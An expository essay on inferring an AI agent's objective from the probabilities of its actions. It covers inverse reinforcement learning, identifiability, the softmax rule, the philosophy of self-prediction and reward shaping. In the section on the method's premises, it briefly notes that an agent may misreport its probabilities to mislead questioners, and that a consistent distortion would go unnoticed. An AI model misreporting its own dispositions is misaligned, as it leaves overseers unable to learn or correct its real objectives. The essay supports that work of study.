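# Inferring an AI agent's objectives from the probabilities it assigns to its own actions

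## The problem of inferring an objective from behaviour

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a shopper, a chess program, or a language model that can run commands on a computer. Its objective is what its behaviour promotes. People often have to infer that objective, because nobody wrote it down or because the designers cannot be sure that training produced the one they intended. They usually infer it from what the agent does. Economists infer what consumers want from what they buy, and since about 2000 machine learning researchers have inferred the goals of drivers and pilots from recordings of driving and flying.

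Another kind of evidence is the probability that an agent would take each available action, including in situations it has never faced. These probabilities are hard to get from people, but a language model computes one for every possible next piece of text before it produces any, and anyone can ask it in plain words what it would do. Whether these probabilities reveal an objective better than observed choices do depends partly on mathematics and partly on assumptions about the agent.

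### Policies, rewards and discounting

Most of the theory models an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes one of the available actions. The environment then moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and may put all the probability on one action.

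A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent is assumed to maximise their total over time. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the total. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted total that the agent can expect afterwards. An action's value can differ greatly from its reward. If a win at chess scores 1, a loss −1 and everything else 0, almost every move has a reward of zero, but a move that sets up a win has a high value.

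Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for machine learning as recovering a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether observations of an optimal controller reveal the cost function it minimises. Economists took up their own version in the 1970s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at nearly the same equations under different names. The largest published application they know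 of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Why anyone wants the objective

A policy fitted to a record of an agent's behaviour is enough to copy the agent in the circumstances where it was observed, but the policy can fail when those circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged "ants" from demonstrations and then disabled two of the legs. An ant trained to match the demonstrated behaviour failed completely. Another ant, trained on a reward function that the researchers had inferred in a form meant to carry over to new conditions, developed a crawling gait that was not in any of the demonstrations.

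Economists want to know people's preferences as well as their habits for the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data cannot directly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish car owners want, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other tax rates. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, argue more generally that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

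All this holds only if the inferred reward function is the right one. Usually a great many functions fit the observed behaviour, and two that fit it equally well can predict different behaviour in a new environment.

### Why observed choices leave the objective open

Even if an observer knows an agent's whole policy and knows that it is optimal, many reward functions could explain it. One gives the same reward to every action in every state, which makes every policy optimal. Cao and colleagues point out a less trivial kind. Where each state has one observed best action, the reward function can give that action any positive reward and the others zero.

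Ng and Russell described the whole set of candidates exactly. Take a case in which rewards depend only on the state, so that they form a list R with one number per state, and in which the agent takes action 1 everywhere. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a, and let I be the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

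(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of discounted totals that the agent collects from each state if it keeps to its policy. The part in front compares the states to which action 1 leads with those to which action a leads. So the condition is only that a single departure from the policy never pays. Every line of it is linear in R, which means that a list of zeros satisfies it, that any solution multiplied by a positive number satisfies it, and that the sum of two solutions satisfies it too. To pick one reward function from this set, Ng and Russell preferred those that make the best action beat the next best by a wide margin and those with small rewards in few states. These are sensible conventions for a programmer who needs an answer. They add no evidence about the agent.

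This difficulty is called the identification problem. An objective is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would rule out all others, except possibly those that differ from it only in stated ways, such as by an added constant. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from observationally equivalent alternatives. If it cannot, more data of the same kind does not help.

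The problem arises even in a single choice, where time and delay play no part. Suppose three outcomes, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0 to one agent and 2, 1.9 and 0 to another. If both agents always take the best outcome on offer, both choose A whenever it is available and B over C when it is not, so no sequence of such choices can tell them apart. The choices reveal only how each agent ranks the outcomes. The economic theory of revealed preference reconstructs a buyer's utility function from purchases at different prices. For this setting, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) states the general point that any increasing transformation of a utility function that fits the purchases also fits them.

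The missing distances matter as soon as the situation changes. Suppose each agent can choose between B for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C. If the agents judge a gamble by its average worth, this one is worth 1.2 to both. The first agent takes the gamble and the second takes B, so the observer learns that B is worth less than 1.2 to the first agent and more than 1.2 to the second. More choices between gambles could eventually locate the worth of B, but slowly, since each one yields only an inequality.

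### What probabilities add

People choose differently on different days in the same observed situation, and a theory in which everyone always picks the single best action cannot explain this. Economists explain it with the random utility model, in which the agent does always take the best action, but part of each action's value is hidden from the observer. That part may depend on a mood, a private circumstance or a detail missing from the record. Because the observer cannot see it, the choice looks random to them, although it is not random to the agent.

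Write v(a) for the part of action a's value that stays the same from one occasion to the next, and let the hidden part be a fresh random draw for each action on each occasion. The probability of an action is then the chance that its total comes out highest. For one convenient distribution of the hidden part, the Gumbel distribution, the sum works out neatly. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the steps. At unit scale, the chance that action i's total falls below some level x is exp(−exp(v(i) − x)). Multiplying these chances for all the rivals of action a, weighting by the likelihood that a's own total is exactly x, and adding up over every x leaves exp(v(a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the actions. With a general noise scale λ the result is

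P(a) = exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ exp(v(b)/λ),

where the sum runs over every available action b. This is the softmax rule. When λ is close to zero the agent almost always takes the best action, and as λ grows its choices approach a uniform lottery. The formula also has a second derivation. Kang proves that an agent with no hidden circumstances at all, which earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, follows the same rule, and that no record of states and actions could distinguish the two agents. Whether real agents obey the rule is a separate matter, and there are good reasons for doubt.

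For the two agents above, with λ = 1, the rule gives these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: worth | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent: probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Second agent: worth | 2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Second agent: probability | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

Both agents still choose A more often than anything else. But the second agent takes B almost as often as A, and the first does not. To get back from the probabilities to the values, take the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities. The sum at the bottom of the formula is the same for both actions and cancels, which leaves

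ln(P(a)/P(b)) = (v(a) − v(b))/λ.

The log-odds of A against B are 1 for the first agent and 0.1 for the second, apart from rounding, and these equal the differences in worth between A and B. The log-odds of A against C are 2 for both agents. Adding 100 to all three values would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of the values remains unknown, but it doesn't affect a choice among the three. When actions also affect later choices, the log-odds give differences in value that include expected future rewards, and separating out the immediate reward takes further work.

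An observer can also estimate the probabilities from the agent's behaviour. Cao and colleagues note that if an agent returns to a state again and again, the share of visits on which it takes an action converges to the action's probability. A long enough record of a noisy agent therefore contains the same information as the probabilities, but only for the states that the agent keeps revisiting. The record may need to be very long. For the second agent, the probabilities of A and B are so close that an observer would need to see the same choice roughly 1,700 times before the typical sampling error in the estimated log-odds fell to 0.05, half the gap between the two actions. An observer who is told the correct probabilities to three decimal places can calculate the gap immediately.

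### The proposal and its premises

These two advantages, finer information per situation and access to situations that never occur, suggest a method. An observer describes to the agent many counterfactual scenarios, meaning situations it is not in, and obtains the probability of every action it might take in each. The observer then turns the probabilities into log-odds, treats each as an equation about differences in value, and solves the equations for the objective. Krishnamurthy has already discussed an observer who chooses the test situations, by flying a drone in deliberate manoeuvres and inferring from an adversary's radar responses what the radar is maximising. That observer has to fly the drone, but this method only requires describing each scenario.

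Suppose, for example, that an agent cares about hours saved and dollars saved, each with a fixed weight, and that λ = 1. In one scenario, option X saves 2 hours and 20 dollars more than option Y, and the log-odds in favour of X are 1.4. In another, X saves 2 hours more but costs 10 dollars more, and the log-odds are 0.5. The scenarios differ by 30 dollars and by 0.9 in log-odds, so a dollar has weight 0.03, and substituting this into either scenario gives an hour a weight of 0.4. The agent therefore values an hour at about 13 dollars, and this exchange rate would be the same at any noise scale. The two weights can be used to predict the agent's choice between any two options that differ in time and money.

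The method rests on four premises.

- The agent has such probabilities. There must be some fact about how likely it is to take each action in a situation that exists only as a description. For a person who has not thought about the matter, or whose choice would turn on details that the description omits, it is unclear what that fact would be.

- The scenarios vary enough. If the quicker option had also been the cheaper one in every scenario, always by 10 dollars for each hour, all the equations would have been multiples of one another. Any number of them would have left the two weights undetermined.

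- The probabilities depend on the agent's values in a known way. The calculation above used the softmax rule and a noise scale of 1. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has the same need, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, emphasise: an algorithm can infer a reward function from a policy only with the help of a behavioural model, an assumption about how the one produces the other. They consider the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour practically impossible to capture in full.

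- The reports are accurate and honest. An agent may be wrong about what it would do, and it may also have reasons to mislead whoever is asking. Errors that vary at random from one scenario to the next would show up as equations that contradict one another. A steady distortion would not. If the agent answered every question as though a dollar mattered to it twice as much as it does, the equations would agree perfectly and their solution would be wrong.

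## What it means for an agent to have a probability for its own action

The method's first premise is that the agent has a probability for each action it might take. For an agent that thinks before it acts and can also talk about itself, several numbers fit that description, and they may differ.

### Three probabilities for one action

Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. For each request, the model writes a few paragraphs of reasoning and then one word, either "approve" or "refer". "Refer" passes the case to a human. A regular customer requests a refund two days after the deadline. How probable is it that the model approves it?

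A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, each a word or part of a word, by applying the softmax formula to scores it computes. The quickest way to get a probability for an action is to make the model reply without reasoning and read off the probability that its first token is "approve". If this is 0.55, the figure is exact and takes a single step of computation, but it describes a model that doesn't reason. When the model does reason, its first token is something like "The" or "Let", and the probability of that token has almost no bearing on whether the model approves the refund.

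The policy probability is the probability with which the agent's own decision process produces the action, and here that process includes the reasoning. Write s for the situation and c for a text of reasoning that the model might produce. Then

P(approve | s) = Σ P(c | s) × P(approve | s, c),

where the sum runs over every possible text c. The model's scores fix every term, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But there are far too many possible texts for anyone to add up. The policy probability is a perfectly definite number that nobody can read directly.

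A researcher can estimate the probability that the model takes an action after reasoning by running it from the beginning many times and counting how often it does so. If it approves the refund in 80 of 100 runs, this sampled frequency is 0.80. The gap between 0.80 and the probability without reasoning, 0.55, is too large to be sampling error. Reasoning has changed the decision, perhaps because the model's reasoning often mentions how long the customer has been buying from the shop. If the reasoning leaves the decision open, the researcher can get a steadier estimate by recording the probability of "approve" at the end of the reasoning in each run and averaging these. If the reasoning ends with "so I should approve this", the recorded probability is close to 1 and the average is hardly steadier than the count.

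A stated forecast is the model's answer, such as "about 95 per cent", when someone asks how likely it is to approve the request. The model generates this answer as text, just as it generates its other outputs, but in response to a question about itself instead of a request to process. The answer has its own probability, since the model might write "90" on another run. Nothing in the mechanism forces the forecast to match the model's behaviour, so experiments are needed to find out how closely they match.

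These differences carry over to any objective that an observer infers. The log-odds of approving are 0.20 for the first-token reading, 1.39 for the sampled frequency and 2.94 for the forecast. Under the softmax rule with the same noise scale throughout, the forecast would imply a gap in value between the two actions nearly fifteen times as large as the first-token reading does. The policy probability also depends on how the operator sets up the model, so any probability applies to the model only under particular instructions and settings. For example, the temperature setting divides the scores before the softmax formula applies, so doubling it halves the log-odds of one token against another.

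### When counting is too slow

Counting runs is the most direct check on what an agent does, but it can take a great many of them. If an action has probability p, its share of n independent runs typically misses p by √(p(1−p)/n). A small error in p produces an error in the log-odds that is larger by a factor of 1/(p(1−p)). Multiplying the two gives the typical sampling error of the log-odds:

1/√(n·p(1−p)).

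For p = 0.8 and 100 runs this is 0.25, which is tolerable for many purposes. Rare actions are much harder to measure.

| Probability of the action | Typical error in log-odds after 1,000 runs | Runs needed for an error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 178 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 1,616 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 16,016 |

An error of 1.0 in the log-odds means that the odds are wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Even that understates the error in the last row, because in 37 per cent of batches of 1,000 runs the action would never occur and the estimated log-odds would be minus infinity.

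Rare actions also involve large differences in value. Under the softmax rule with a noise scale of 1, an action with probability 0.001 is worth 6.9 less than its only alternative. Counting how often an agent takes each action is least useful for learning what it would almost never do and how strongly it is set against doing it. If a single token settles the action, an observer can read a probability of 0.001 from the model's scores as easily as one of 0.8, without having to collect a very large number of samples. If the model reasons first, the observer can't read the probability this way, and the only shortcut is an accurate forecast.

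### Whether an agent can predict what it is deciding

A forecast is useful only if the agent has some belief for it to report. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about whether an agent can have a credence, or degree of belief, about an act while it is still deciding whether to perform it. This dispute affects stated forecasts but not policy probabilities, because a model can have a probability of approving a refund without any belief about itself, just as a coin can have a probability of landing heads.

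The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent's probabilities for its own options have no place in its deliberation. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction, and *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) defends it against a critique by Wlodek Rabinowicz. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. In the weak version, a deliberating agent never gives any of its options a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This is easy to accept, since someone already certain of what they will do seems to have nothing left to decide. In the strong version, the agent gives its options no probabilities at all. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) illustrates this with a diner choosing between red and white wine. If the strong version is correct, the diner cannot rationally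 think red twice as likely as white, although a friend across the table can.

### The argument from betting

A traditional way to measure someone's credence is to find the price at which they will bet. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if it rains. If the most a person would pay for the ticket is 45 dollars, and the least they would sell it for is also 45 dollars, their credence in rain is 0.45.

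Spohn pointed out in 1977 that betting odds don't measure an agent's probabilities for its own acts. Suppose act A is worth 10 dollars more to an agent than act B, and someone offers it a ticket that costs 20 dollars and pays 32 if it does B. The agent should buy the ticket and do B, because it gains 12 dollars from the bet and gives up only 10. If the ticket instead costs 10 dollars and pays 16, the odds are the same, but the agent would gain only 6 dollars, so it should refuse the ticket and do A. It should accept a ticket that costs 990 dollars and pays 1,002, despite the much worse odds, because it would again gain 12 dollars. The agent's willingness to bet depends only on whether it would gain more than 10 dollars from the bet.

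A bookmaker who offered the agent many different bets that pay if it does B would learn how much more the agent values A than B, but not how likely the agent thinks it is to do B. This is because, as Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, a bet on one's own present act is just an extra reward for performing it. Such bets are still useful for inferring an objective, because the method aims to find the gap in value, and the smallest payment that changes the agent's choice measures that gap without using probabilities.

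Levi's version concerns a bet on the better act, A. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if the agent does A. At any price below 100 dollars, the agent does best by buying the ticket and doing A, so its betting rate for A is 1. If credences are betting rates, the agent is certain that it will do A. In that case B is no longer something it might do, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi concludes that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own options if it wants such a theory to guide it. Levi states that the argument depends on equating credences with betting rates, and does not claim that an agent with such credences contradicts itself.

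Rabinowicz objects that an agent can be ready to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt about the swerve. Similarly, an agent with any doubt about whether it will do A should hesitate to pay nearly 100 dollars for the ticket by itself. Levi replies that an agent considering the ticket by itself is no longer deliberating about A, so the example supports the thesis. Levi's reply seems right about the structure of the choice, but it shows that a bet is a bad way to measure the agent's doubt, not that the doubt is impossible.

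Rabinowicz and Hájek both draw that conclusion. Hájek is highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident after taking a bet that paid a million dollars for it, because trying to win could prevent sleep. The bet would change the credence it was meant to measure. Rabinowicz notes that bets on future acts have the same problem. Betting today that one will cycle to work next month gives one a reason to cycle, yet nearly everyone, including Levi, accepts that people can have credences about what they will do next month. A bet that the agent forgets as soon as it has made it would avoid the problem, though Rabinowicz admits that this is pure fiction for people. It is easy to arrange with a language model, since one copy can take the bet and another copy, whose conversation contains no trace of it, can make the choice. The copy that bets is then a well-informed onlooker,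 and nobody denies that onlookers can have credences.

Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would work, in principle, for an act A that the agent is still deciding whether to do. The agent commits to trading a ticket on A at a fixed price without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell. Suppose the ticket pays 100 dollars if the agent does A, and the price is 60. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in A expects to break even on either side. With a credence of 0.7, it expects to gain 10 dollars as a buyer and lose 10 as a seller, so it declines if it guards against the worst case. Only the price that matches its credence is acceptable. But as soon as the agent suspects which side it will be on, it has a motive to do A or to avoid it, and Rabinowicz doesn't regard this as a promising way to obtain anyone's probabilities. Payment by scoring rules, the usual modern substitute for bets, has the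 same problem whenever the forecaster controls the outcome.

### The argument that such probabilities are idle

Spohn's other argument is about deliberation rather than bets. An agent choosing between acts considers what each would lead to and how good that would be, then performs the one it likes best. It doesn't use the probability that it will perform a given act. Since neither its choices nor its preferences would reveal such a probability, Spohn sees no sense in attributing one to it. Levi allows that an agent might have such probabilities, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

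James Joyce, a defender of such credences, accepts much of this. In passages that Liu and Price quote, he agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do A" to "I should do A". But Joyce thinks that agents need beliefs about their own decisions if deliberation is to cause action. As the agent learns the merits of A, it grows more confident that it is deciding on A, and when it becomes certain, it has made up its mind. A belief about one's own decision helps to make itself true, and so supplies its own evidence, whereas becoming more confident of sunshine because one wants it would be wishful thinking.

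Rabinowicz suggests a more mundane use. An agent that hardly ever takes options that look poor can save effort by giving them little thought. Hájek points out that credences also record uncertainty, whether or not they guide a choice. Someone weighing two job offers might reasonably think they are more likely to accept one after the dean adds 10,000 dollars to its salary, even though they are still undecided. These replies refute the claim that such credences cannot exist, but they are weaker evidence that most agents have precise ones.

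An agent's view of what it will do can also change what its acts are worth. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, analyses an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. An assassin can shoot a king whose death would be a good thing. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10, and holding fire 0. Of people in the assassin's position, 30 per cent have a brain lesion that would make them miss. The lesion also makes people bolder, so 70 per cent of those who have it shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. At first sight, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the assassin is inclined to shoot. But 75 per cent of those who shoot have the lesion, and an assassin who took this into account would value shooting at −5 and be inclined to hold fire.

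Joyce argues that the assassin should act only once these leanings have settled, which happens when it gives the lesion a probability of one half and both acts are worth exactly 0. The probability of shooting is then 0.4 or 0.6, depending on how the assassin revises its other beliefs as its leanings change. So the log-odds of shooting are about −0.4 or +0.4 although the acts are equally good, and an observer who applied the softmax rule would wrongly infer that the assassin values them differently. Joyce interprets the settled probabilities as the relative strengths of the agent's motives. The case is contrived, but anything similar in an agent's real decisions would make the method give wrong results even if the agent reported its credences perfectly.

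### Looking at reasons instead of evidence

Hájek raises a puzzle for the strong thesis. A deliberating agent has most of the evidence that onlookers have about its habits, and it can also feel its own inclinations. It would be odd if the agent, which has the best evidence, were the only one unable to form a credence about what it will do.

Hájek objects to the idea that an agent's credences about its own action vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends, because no standard rule for learning from evidence produces such changes. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps in belief are common. In their example, Miss Marple is 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something new and goes into the garden to think. She has given up her old probability and not yet settled on a new one, although a constable who has missed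 the new evidence may still have a settled opinion. If thinking takes time, ordinary learning also produces these gaps.

Liu and Price base their main explanation on an idea that the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. People have to search their memory to learn whether they believed yesterday that it would rain, but to learn whether they believe it is raining now, they just look out of the window. They answer a question about their own belief by answering one about the weather. Liu and Price argue that someone making a decision answers "what am I going to do?" in the same way, by working out what to do. The decision-maker weighs reasons, whereas an onlooker would weigh evidence about the decision-maker's character.

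Suppose the owner of a guest house asks at breakfast whether you will have toast, and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. Your answer about today is an order, while your answer about tomorrow is a prediction. If she asked both questions about today, your order would already settle whether you order toast, so a prediction would add no information.

Liu and Price concede that much of the dispute is about words. If a phone in the guest's pocket predicts toast from past orders, and one counts the phone as part of the agent, then the agent has a credence about its own choice. They also think that Joyce and the defenders of the thesis differ mainly in terminology, because what Joyce calls a belief about one's decision, others would call a half-formed intention. Under either name, this state responds to the reasons the agent has considered so far and depends little on the agent's track record.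 A researcher who reads a model's output scores or counts its runs is in the same position as the phone, so transparency does not prevent the researcher from assigning probabilities to the model's actions.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek in the same volume, objects that choosing a wine is too easy to show the problem. Vavova instead compares someone who is thinking of training for a marathon and has kept 30 per cent of past exercise resolutions with an athlete who always keeps resolutions but has only a 30 per cent chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. Yet the first person can decide to keep training, while the athlete cannot decide to win the lottery. Vavova argues that people who treat their own resolution as a lottery are mistaken about what is up to them, and may bring about the failure they predict.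 But ignoring the record is also a mistake, since a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange for help. On this view, people can still predict their own actions while deliberating, but deliberation complicates the prediction, mostly when the act is hard to carry out. Vavova leaves open what credence the would-be runner should have.

This complication can seriously distort an inferred objective. If the would-be runner sincerely answers "90 per cent", the log-odds are 2.2 in favour of training, whereas the record gives 0.8 against it. The answer may express what the person is resolved to do, and someone might well care more about that than about the record. But if the objective is what the person's behaviour promotes, the record is better evidence, and the log-odds from the answer have the wrong sign.

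### Scenarios the agent is not deciding

Nearly all of this concerns an act the agent is currently deciding on. Levi agrees that an agent can assign probabilities to its acts when it is not deliberating about them. Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s first worked out how to measure credences by bets, allowed that people can predict their own future choices, though only by dissociating themselves from their future selves. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn considered extending the thesis to future acts. Rabinowicz finds this deeply worrying, because nobody could then predict what they would do next week. A counterfactual scenario is even further from current deliberation, because the agent may never face it. If a researcher asks a model how it would handle a refund request that no customer has made, the thesis in Levi's form doesn't apply.

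The thesis can still apply to such a scenario when the agent is currently making a similar decision. In Hájek's example, someone is deciding whether to have pizza tonight and expects to choose the same way next Tuesday, so any credence about Tuesday implies one about tonight. This can happen even when the two choices are imperfectly linked. Suppose a model is deciding on a real refund request, and thinks it would approve a similar hypothetical one with probability 0.9 if it approves the real one and 0.3 if it does not. A credence of 0.6 that it would approve the hypothetical request then implies a credence of (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5 that it will approve the real one. Someone who accepts the strong thesis has to prohibit both credences. In practice, evaluators can avoid this problem by asking about hypothetical cases when no similar decision is pending.

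An agent asked to predict its action may answer by making the decision, and this is harder to prevent. If the guest-house owner changes the rules so that guests order a day ahead, her question about tomorrow's toast becomes a request for a decision, even if she words it as before. The same happens when a model has reason to think that its answer will become its instructions. An agent may also decide when its answer isn't binding, because the obvious way to predict its action is to think through the scenario and see what it concludes. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short forum post, describes the extreme case, in which an agent models its own thinking well enough that it makes the decision in the course of predicting it. One commenter objected that people are more like two agents sharing a skull, one that talks and one that at least partly controls what happens. For an agent like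 that, even a complete deliberation in words would be a poor forecast of what it does.

If agents decide in advance, their probabilities lose the fine detail that made them attractive for this method. Take the earlier pair of agents, who both value A at 2, while one values B at 1 and the other at 1.9. Choosing only between A and B, with the same noise scale, they pick A with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.52. But if each works out which option is best, both will conclude that it is A, and they may both report that they are almost certain to choose it. Their forecasts then approach 1, as Levi's betting rates do, and show only the order of the two options. To report 0.73 or 0.52, an agent has to view itself as an onlooker would, and ask how often it would choose A across many occasions on which its moods, its train of thought or the details of the case were different.

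Even an agent that is good at forecasting its own actions can fail if it knows the forecast when it chooses. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) imagines Bob, who avoids any act predicted with a probability of 50 per cent or more and performs any act predicted with a lower one. A machine forecasts Bob's behaviour with 99 per cent accuracy as long as he doesn't see the forecasts. Once he sees them, no forecast can be right, because a probability of 50 per cent or more guarantees that he won't act and a lower one guarantees that he will. Askell adds that Bob might be making the forecasts himself. A person who has told a researcher what they would do may later remember the answer and try to honour or defy it. A language model can't do this if it makes its forecast in one conversation and its choice in another, and no information passes between them.

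## What exact action probabilities determine about a reward

In the example of hours and dollars, an observer could read the objective directly from the log-odds because no further choices followed. Most choices do lead to further choices, and the log-odds then combine immediate rewards with expected future ones. To see how far an observer can separate the two, we can consider the best case, in which the agent follows the softmax rule and the observer knows the exact probability of each action in each state, the noise scale λ, the discount factor γ, and the probability that each action leads to each next state.

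### Working back from probabilities to rewards

Write f(s, a) for the reward of action a in state s, and v(s) for the discounted total that the agent expects from state s onwards. In these symbols, with E for the average over the states s′ to which the action may lead, the value of action a is

q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)].

The agent here earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which is one of the two ways of arriving at the softmax rule. Including that bonus, its total from a state is

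v(s) = λ ln Σ exp(q(s, b)/λ),

where the sum runs over every available action b. This is a smoothed version of the value of the best action, and it approaches that value as λ shrinks to zero. The same sum stands at the bottom of the softmax formula, so the probability of action a in state s shortens to

π(a|s) = exp((q(s, a) − v(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms, substituting for q and rearranging gives

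f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right except v. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that the probabilities contain no information about v. The observer can assign any number to each state, and the formula will give a reward function for which a softmax agent would produce exactly the observed probabilities. Every reward function that fits the probabilities can be obtained this way.

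The proof is short. Suppose the observer picks arbitrary numbers v(s) and computes f from them, and let V(s) be the totals that a softmax agent with reward f would really expect. Write g(s) for (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting f into the formula for the total gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]),

which is an average over the actions. Now look at the state where g is largest. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the largest g is at most γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1 it cannot be positive. By the same argument, the smallest g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the agent behaves as observed.

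Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy determines only n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one v(s) per state. Adding the same amount to every v(s) adds a constant to every reward and alters no choice, but any other change to them changes the agent's objective.

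Cao and colleagues tried to recover the rewards from the policy in a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. The policy gave them 40 independent probabilities, but there were 50 unknown rewards. From six random starting points, a standard optimiser found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were not the true ones. The optimiser had the exact policy, so sampling error did not cause the difference.

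### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had described the same freedom from the designer's side. Someone training a robot to reach a distant goal may want to add small rewards for progress, so that it learns faster. The danger is that the robot learns to collect the small rewards instead, for example by going back and forth over the same stretch. Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

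γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The robot then receives the discounted potential of each state it enters and pays the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole run the payments cancel in pairs. All that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which the robot cannot influence, so its best policy is the same as before.

Replacing v by v − Φ in the formula for f adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward, so choosing a different v amounts to shaping. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) makes this connection explicit. For softmax agents, a change of reward leaves the policy unchanged if and only if it is a case of shaping.

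*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the best policy, so it doesn't affect an agent that always takes its best action. Without more knowledge of the environment, no other change is guaranteed to preserve that policy. A softmax agent with a known λ does reveal the scale of its rewards, because doubling them all would double its log-odds.

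### Two rooms and two buttons

An example shows why this freedom matters. A robot moves between a kitchen and a study by pressing a red or a blue button at each step. Red keeps it in the same room and blue moves it to the other one. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in the kitchen, whichever button it presses. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

The robot can reach the same two rooms from either room, so the kitchen is worth exactly 1 more than the study. The button that leads to the kitchen is therefore worth 0.9 more than the other, and the robot presses it with probability 0.71. We now shape this reward with a potential of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study.

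| Room and button | Leads to | Kitchen reward | Shaped twin | Probability under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, red | Kitchen | 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Kitchen, blue | Study | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Study, red | Study | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Study, blue | Kitchen | 0 | 0.9 | 0.71 |

The twin reward function gives 0.9 for pressing red in the kitchen or blue in the study. Each room then has one button worth 0.9 and one worth nothing, so the rooms are equally good and the robot has no reason to look ahead. It prefers the rewarded button by 0.9, which gives the same action probabilities as before. These probabilities therefore fit both a robot that likes the kitchen and one that likes pressing certain buttons.

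An observer who treated the log-odds as differences in immediate reward would infer the twin. Doing so amounts to giving every state the same v, or assuming that the agent doesn't care about the future. According to Cao and colleagues, many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make this assumption.

Suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so that red now moves the robot and blue keeps it in place. The reward for each button in each room stays the same.

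| Probability of pressing red | Kitchen reward | Shaped twin |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring, in the kitchen | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Original wiring, in the study | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Swapped wiring, in the kitchen | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Swapped wiring, in the study | 0.71 | 0.29 |

After adapting to the new wiring, the robot whose reward favours the kitchen changes buttons and still heads for the kitchen 71 per cent of the time. The robot with the twin reward presses the same buttons as before, which now take it to the study 71 per cent of the time. An observer who had inferred the wrong reward would mispredict the robot's behaviour in both rooms.

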